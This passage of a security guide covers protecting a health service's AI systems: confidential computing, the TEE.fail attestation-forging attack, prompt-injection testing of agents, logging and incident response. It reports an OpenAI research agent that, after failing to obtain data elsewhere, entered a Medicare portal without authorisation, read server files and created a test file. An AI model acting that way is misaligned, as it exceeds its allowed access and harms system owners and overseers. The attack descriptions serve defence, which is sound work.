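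Giving a user a whole server means they share its chips with no one, but full control of the machine may also let them alter its firmware, the built-in software that starts it and runs its components. Guo and Tomlinson list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers among the parts with their own firmware. They note that attacks on the start-up software become feasible when a centre rents out bare machines. A researcher, or a thief using the researcher's account, could leave malicious code in the firmware for the next user, and erasing the disk would not remove it.

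The defence begins with a hardware root of trust, a small component that nobody can alter after manufacture. When the server starts, this component checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to use keys set in the hardware to check that the manufacturer signed their firmware. The chip must refuse any other firmware, even from someone with full control of the server, because firmware operates all the chip's other protections.

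An attacker can reinstall old firmware that still has a valid signature because the manufacturer signed it before anyone knew of its flaws, so the health service keeps a list of approved versions. Each time a server passes from one university project to another, a program restarts it, compares every component's firmware with the list, and blocks the next job if anything differs. If this takes ten minutes and happens 20 times a week across the university servers, it uses less than three and a half hours of server time a week.

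### Confidential computing step by step

Separation does not protect the X-rays or the company's weights from the operator, who controls every server. Confidential computing is meant to do this by processing the data inside an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. For the X-ray model, it works like this:

1. **Measured start-up.** Before each program runs, the hardware records its fingerprint. It combines each new fingerprint with the previous result: new value = fingerprint of (old value + next program's fingerprint). An altered program therefore changes the final value, and nothing that runs later can change it back.
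2. **Attestation.** The hardware signs the final value with a secret key of its own. It includes a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected area.
3. **Release of keys.** The company's key server checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key, so that only the protected area can open it. The health service makes the same check before it sends an X-ray.
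4. **Processing.** The protected program decrypts the weights and the X-ray and runs the model. The hardware blocks other programs from its memory and disables the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
5. **Re-encryption.** The program encrypts its findings for the health service before they leave the protected area.

NVIDIA has published a design of this kind for running a company's model on a customer's own machines. The company keeps control of the model's weights without seeing the inputs or answers. The customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what may be logged.

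A supplier may offer a weaker version of this protection under the same name. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the operator decrypts each request before passing it to the protected area. This protects the model's weights but lets the operator see every X-ray. The health service's contract should require that only the protected program can decrypt requests.

### Who is excluded and who still has to be trusted

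If it works as intended, confidential computing keeps out the operator's administrators, other users of the server, and any intruder who has taken over the server's operating system. It would have made the container flaws much less useful for theft, though an intruder could still have switched the server off.

Both sides still have to trust the chip makers, whose hardware does the measuring and signing, and the protected program itself. Attestation identifies the program that is running but doesn't check what it does with the data, so an approved program that copies X-rays to a log would still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the program's source code. Each party should also be able to build the program independently and compare the result, because whoever does the only build could add something that is not in the source.

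The key server is another weak point. If the company keeps it in a cloud account, a thief with an administrator's password may be able to bypass the protected area by changing the rule that controls who receives the key, then decrypting a stored copy of the weights. For SL4, RAND calls for a key that the protected area generates and never releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this can be difficult because some protected areas have no permanent storage and would lose the key in a restart. The health service should ask bidders what happens to the key if the power fails.

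Confidential computing also does not prevent prompt injection or correct wrong permissions. A model running in protected memory will still follow malicious instructions in a letter, and the program will then encrypt the stolen record and send it to the attacker.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the processors used for most confidential computing. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and recorded the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

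The traffic was encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel's and AMD's chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, which the team used to work out secret keys. These included attestation signing keys from fully updated machines that passed the makers' own trust checks. With those keys, the researchers could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI jobs that appeared protected but were not.

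Every other step depends on attestation, so forging it undermines them all. A dishonest operator could falsely tell the X-ray company's key server that the protected program was running, receive the key and copy the weights. The health service would see an equally convincing forged statement and send its X-rays.

The chipmakers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but calls physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that Intel plans no fix either. Because the attacker has to open the server, this position is defensible for buyers who mainly fear hackers on the internet, but much less satisfactory for those who use confidential computing because they do not trust the people in the building.

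The health service can watch for this attack in its own centre, where it controls the guards and can notice when somebody opens a server. The X-ray company has to rely on those guards too, and will probably want to inspect the arrangements. The health service cannot check who opens the machines in the foreign cloud, so it keeps patient data out of that cloud even if the provider offers confidential computing.

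The health service also treats repairs as possible attacks. When a technician opens a server that handles patient data, the key server stops releasing keys to it. Two employees then compare the memory slots with reference photographs before they restore its access. This check would reveal a device that was still attached, but not one that somebody had used to extract a key and then removed. So after any unexplained opening, the health service replaces the processor and removes the old one's identity from its approved list.

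### What current AI chips lack

The SL5 draft explains that an attack on a server's main processor can also defeat a GPU's protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in that processor both to keep other programs out of the memory and to check the code. They want the AI chip to control its own memory and refuse the server access, even if an intruder controls the server completely.

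They also want chips to encrypt everything they send one another. The assistant's model runs across eight chips, so protecting only each chip's memory would leave the connections between them exposed. Data has to be readable inside a chip during a calculation, so the chips should also detect physical tampering and perhaps erase their secrets when they do.

An intruder who controls the order in which approved operations run could use them to steal model weights. For example, one operation might copy a block of numbers and another might send results to the server. Each is harmless when the model uses it normally, but the intruder could use the first to copy weights to where results are stored and the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues found no mechanism in current products that prevents this.

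There are two possible ways to isolate users who share the same chips. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the need for users to trust the main processor, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A buyer can try merging without waiting for the chip makers, but it makes the software harder to write and maintain.

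Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether separate racks are enough for the most valuable systems or whether they need separate rooms or buildings. The health service can't settle that question, but it can test the chips it buys. Before accepting a delivery, its engineers check that they can't read a chip's protected memory from the server, load unsigned firmware or obtain a valid attestation for an altered program.

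### Which jobs may share a chip

Patient data needs SL4 and the university projects only SL2, and an SL4 attacker could wait for the next container flaw. The service therefore gives the two groups separate clusters:

| Jobs | What they may share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different clinicians' questions to the assistant | The same chips at the same time | One service handles both, and checks each clinician's permissions |
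| The assistant and training on hospital letters | The same servers at different times, after clearing the memory | Both need SL4 and have the same owner |
| The assistant and the X-ray model | The cluster, but no server | The company's program is outside code, and its weights need a protected area |
| Two university projects | Partitions of one chip, each in its own virtual machine | The possible harm is modest, and whole chips would cost seven times as much |
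| Members of one university project | One chip in turns | They already share their data |
| A university project and anything with patient data | Only the building, power and staff | A successful escape could expose 30 million records |

Auditors can test the arrangement without inventing a new attack:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| No data remains in a chip's memory after a job | A tester fills the memory with a known pattern, ends the job and searches for the pattern from the next one |
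| Taking over a university server gives no route to patient data | The tester receives full control of one and has a week to try |
| Servers refuse firmware that is not on the approved list | The tester installs an old version with a valid signature |
| The key server refuses an altered program | The tester changes one byte and requests the key |
| An opened server receives no keys | A technician opens a case without warning anyone |

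The health service gives 30 of its 38 servers to patient work and eight to the universities. It doesn't lend out the 30, and uses their idle hours for its own retraining and model tests. Researchers will object that many of the 30 sit idle at night. If ten do so for 12 hours, 80 chips go unused, which at $2 an hour each is $1,920 a night or about $700,000 a year. The health service's own jobs recover part of that money. Clearing the memory and checking the firmware each morning would make lending safer, but a single flaw in those checks would let an intruder stay on a server until the patients' data returned to it.

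## Testing the defences, detecting intrusions and recovering

Most of the health service's requirements already have a test, but parts that pass on their own can fail once engineers connect them. The health service therefore tests the whole system with invented patients before any clinician uses the assistant.

### Four tests before opening

1. **Configuration audit, one week.** A program compares every setting, permission, open port and firmware version with the approved list. It comes first because it is cheap, and outside testers shouldn't spend their time finding default passwords.
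2. **Penetration test, four weeks.** Hired specialists attack the system as an intruder would. They start once from the internet, once with a clinician's account and once with full control of a university server.
3. **Attacks on the model and its agents, four weeks.** Testers try to make the model recite training letters, and send the referral agent hostile ones. They also send questions that take an unusual amount of computation, because Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can slow or stop a service this way.
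4. **Trial restoration, one day.** Staff wipe a complete copy of the system and rebuild it from backups. The people who do this are those on duty on an ordinary Sunday night, without help from the engineers who built it.

A penetration test finds only some of the faults. To estimate how many it misses, the health service's engineers plant ten faults of different kinds without telling the testers. Suppose the testers find seven of these and 14 real ones. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real faults, and the testers missed about six. The estimate is rough because only ten faults were planted, but it is more informative than a list of only the faults found. The engineers remove the planted faults before opening.

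The system put into service also has to be the one that passed testing. Guo and Tomlinson note that weak controls can let staff deploy the wrong model by accident, and recommend that a person give final approval. The health service's two approvers compare the fingerprint of the installed model with the one in the test report. A new model or a change to the assistant's instructions requires repeating the third test.

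### What a clean result proves

If testers send the referral agent 300 hostile letters and none works, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. If each letter had a probability p of working, the probability that all 300 would fail is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1% and less when p is higher. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

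| Result | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| No successes in 300 trials | 1% |
| One success in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| No successes in 3,000 trials | 0.1% |
| No successes in 30,000 trials | 0.01% |

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the testers had 30 ideas and wrote each one in ten slightly different ways, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which would show only that the rate is below about 10%. The result also covers only the attacks they tried. Open models that resisted almost every fixed message failed against attackers who adapted their attacks.

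The health service therefore adds a test that doesn't depend on a success rate. The testers take the place of the model that reads referral letters and write whatever output they like. If they can get any part of a patient's record sent outside, the design has failed, even if a real letter would rarely hijack the model.

### What to log and how to protect it

Besides prompts and answers, Guo and Tomlinson suggest recording who used which data and which version of a model, because this history can reveal unusual activity. The health service keeps two logs, because the text of a conversation is much more sensitive than the fact that it took place:

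| | Event log | Text log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Time, account, agent, model version, patient code, each command and the amount of data returned | Prompts and answers |
| Size | 200 megabytes a day | 4 gigabytes a day |
| Kept for | Two years | 30 days |
| Who can read it | The security team | Six analysts, who must give a reason for each search |

Keeping prompts for thirty days is not long enough to investigate an intrusion that lasted months, as the one at Cloud One may have. Investigators can still use the event log to find out which records were opened from a stolen account a year ago, but not what the intruder asked about them. If staff suspect an intrusion, two custodians can exempt the relevant prompts from deletion.

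The event log needs protection too. An entry showing that an HIV specialist opened somebody's record reveals almost as much as the record itself. The log therefore contains codes instead of patient numbers, and the list that matches codes to patient numbers is on a separate machine.

One-way links stop intruders in other zones from deleting the logs, but the logs' administrators could still delete them. The health service therefore chains log entries by fingerprint, as it does changes to patient records, and sends the latest fingerprint to the outside auditor every hour. An alarm sounds when any machine sends no entries for five minutes, since an intruder may switch logging off.

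An AI model can help search large volumes of logs, but an attacker who knows that prompts are logged can put instructions for the model in one. The health service's log-reading model therefore has no tools. It can only score each entry and cannot remove any from the analysts' list.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose ten of the assistant's 1 million daily requests are hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It finds nine of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Checking the alarms at three minutes each would take 50 hours a day, and analysts with that workload would soon start closing alarms without reading them.

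Most alarms are false because attacks are rare, and a slightly better detector would not help much. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than nine requests in a million, about a hundredth of its current rate.

Adding a second, different signal is more practical. For example, a program could check whether the account then opened records of patients whom its owner isn't treating. If this check also catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of innocent requests, raising an alarm only when both checks flag a request leaves about eight real alarms and ten false ones a day. Analysts can check all 18 in under an hour. However, the detectors now miss two hostile requests a day instead of one. These figures also assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a doctor covering for a sick colleague may trigger both.

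Decoy records produce very few false alarms. The health service adds 3,000 invented patients to the 30 million real ones, and no clinician has a reason to open their records. A thief who copies 30,000 records at random has a 95% chance of taking at least one decoy, but a thief who wants only one minister's file will probably never open a decoy.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site published statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, and no Australian agency noticed the break-in.

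Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare server would, without requiring a password, carry out instructions typed into its public reporting page.

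| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
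| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials have learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because the breach happened in the early morning in Australia, when it was still the previous day in the United States. The health service sets all its clocks to one time zone so that investigators don't have to reconcile dates during an incident.

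The direct damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". But the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. Comparing the server's files with an approved list every night might have revealed the intrusion within a day, if the test file was still there. The government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

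OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay and apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Services Australia also lost time because staff checked the inbox for outside warnings only once a day, even though its security centre works day and night.

The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised when and how OpenAI disclosed the incident. It also found a weakness in the government's procedures, which officials had designed and tested for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

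In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cyber incidents. It is also considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Like "data shall be secure", "rapidly" is a requirement nobody can test. The review advised the government to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit.

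The health service also requires a duty officer to answer any outside security warning within an hour, and a tester checks this by sending one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Any unauthorised access by an AI agent must be reported to the director within 24 hours, even if no data appears to be missing.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU and Australia

| Event | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of personal data: telling the regulator | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable if serious harm is likely |
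| Breach of personal data: telling the people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | As soon as practicable after the regulator |
| Serious cyber incident at an essential service | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month | Within 12 hours if the effect on critical infrastructure is significant, or 72 hours if it is smaller |

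In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96, so a buyer should check which deadline applies when the contract starts.

These deadlines apply to the organisation that was attacked, and they generally start when it becomes aware of the incident. None of them would have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything in August, when Services Australia did not yet know about the incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is doubtful whether the theft of some health statistics would count as serious. The health service's contracts therefore require any supplier whose software or agent enters a system without permission to telephone the duty officer within 24 hours of finding out.

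Organisations also need enough staff to meet a deadline. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, counted 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia in three years, or between five and six a day. The agency reported 89 data breaches to the privacy regulator in 2024–25, up from 50 the year before. The government objected to OpenAI's 83 days, but it has often been slow itself. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that 117 of the 165 breaches the agency had reported since 2018–19 took 50 days or more to reach the regulator.

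### The first day after three kinds of attack

| Time | Stolen patient records | Copied weights | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Block the account and its access to the key server | Close the outgoing link and cancel the credentials that opened the file | Stop training and withdraw the affected model |
| By hour 4 | List every patient whose key the account used | Establish whether the thief has the whole model, a checkpoint or the small file of additions, and whether he has the key to it | List the suspect author's letters and every model trained on them |
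| By hour 12 | Warn patients in immediate danger, such as someone hiding from a violent partner | Check that nobody altered the copy still in use | Return to the last model trained without those letters |
| By hour 24 | Send the first report to the regulator and prepare letters to the other patients | List the patients whose letters testers have ever made the model recite | Search the text log for harmful answers and alert the clinicians who received them |

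In all three cases, staff save the logs and the machine's memory before they restart anything, because a restart erases the memory. If several attacks happen together, staff deal with poisoned data first, because it can lead to a wrong dose that injures someone within hours.

After a theft of records, the health service has nothing to restore, because its own copy is intact. The harm is that someone else now has the information, and nobody can check whether the thief has deleted every copy. The health service still has to find out who is affected and help them. Separate keys for each patient are most useful at this stage, because the key server's log shows whose records the account unlocked. Without that log, the health service might have to write to all 30 million people.

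The health service cannot recall copied weights either. Replacing the model makes the stolen copy less useful for practising prompt injections, but the thief can still try to extract memorised letters from it. If the thief took only an encrypted file and the key server has no record of releasing the key, the damage is much smaller.

Restoring an earlier version can repair only poisoned data, and only if staff know when the data was poisoned. Retraining is affordable, and costs about $19,000 if it takes 80 GPUs for five days at $2 per GPU-hour. Finding the patients whom the bad model has already affected is harder, because the text log goes back only 30 days. For older answers, the health service can list which clinicians used the model, but not what it told them.

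### The fire in South Korea's government data centre

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at the Daejeon headquarters of South Korea's National Information Resources Service while workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries. The Korea Times (2025) reported that sparks from a battery started the fire, which took nearly 22 hours to put out. The fire destroyed 384 batteries and took 647 government systems offline, including 436 public services.

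The fire destroyed only 96 of these systems. Staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. One of the 96, G-Drive, had no backup. Officials could each store up to 30 gigabytes of work files there, and 858 terabytes were lost. The Asia Business Daily reported that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies lost the documents they had saved on it. The storage was large and slow, which was the reason given for not backing it up elsewhere. But a 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry 858 terabytes in eight days, and later backups would only need to copy the changes. If the disks were too slow even for that, the government should have limited what people could keep on them.

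The other 95 systems had backups, but recovery was still slow. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, meaning spare machines elsewhere that could take over. Backups preserve data, but staff still need machines to run the systems on. Officials later raised the number of affected systems to 709. By 15 October, 19 days after the fire, 309 of these were working again, including 77.5% of those in the most important grade, according to The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the last system came back on 30 December, after 95 days.

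The centre's director said that, apart from G-Drive, the fire caused no significant data loss, although data from the day of the fire was hard to recover. A day's data is a lot for a hospital to lose. The health service changes 200,000 records a day, so it sends changes to its second site every 15 minutes, which limits the loss to about 2,000 records. It also keeps batteries in a separate room behind a fire-resistant wall.

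A second site that copies every change will also copy an intruder's changes. The health service therefore makes a full copy each month and keeps it for a year on storage where no administrator can alter it or delete it early. Twelve copies of the patient database take up only 720 gigabytes.

Restoring an old backup can bring back records that patients had the right to have deleted. The health service deletes a record by destroying its encryption key, but an old backup of the key server still contains that key. Staff therefore keep a list that identifies the destroyed keys without containing them, and they delete those keys again before anyone can use a restored system. The trial restoration includes one patient whose record was deleted, and it fails if his record can be opened.

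### Accepting the system or stopping the launch

The health service's acceptance checklist fits on one page:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Configuration | No unexplained difference from the approved list |
| Penetration test | Testers reach no patient data, and find at least seven of the ten planted faults |
| Memorisation | The model recites training letters no more often than similar letters it has never seen |
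| Hijacked agent | Testers who control the model's output cannot send a record outside |
| Detection | Staff block a tester with a working account within 30 minutes |
| Logs | The auditor's altered entry breaks the chain of fingerprints |
| Restoration | Sunday-night staff restore the records and the model within eight hours |
| Second site | It answers emergency requests within one hour |
| Outside warnings | The duty officer replies within one hour at night |

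Not every failure should delay the opening. If staff take 40 minutes to block the tester instead of 30, the health service can open with a limited number of hospitals and a date for the next test. Other findings should stop the launch, because the first real attack could cause harm that nobody can undo:

- A tester gets from the internet or a university project to patient data.
- A hijacked agent can send out a record or change a prescription without approval.
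- One person can copy the whole database or the weights alone.
- The logs cannot show whose records an account has opened.
- Staff have not managed a full restoration from a copy at another site.
- The installed model is not the one that the testers examined.

The manager who promised the opening date should not decide whether to launch. In the health service, the head of security can stop the launch, and only the minister can overrule her, in writing and with the results of the failed test attached.
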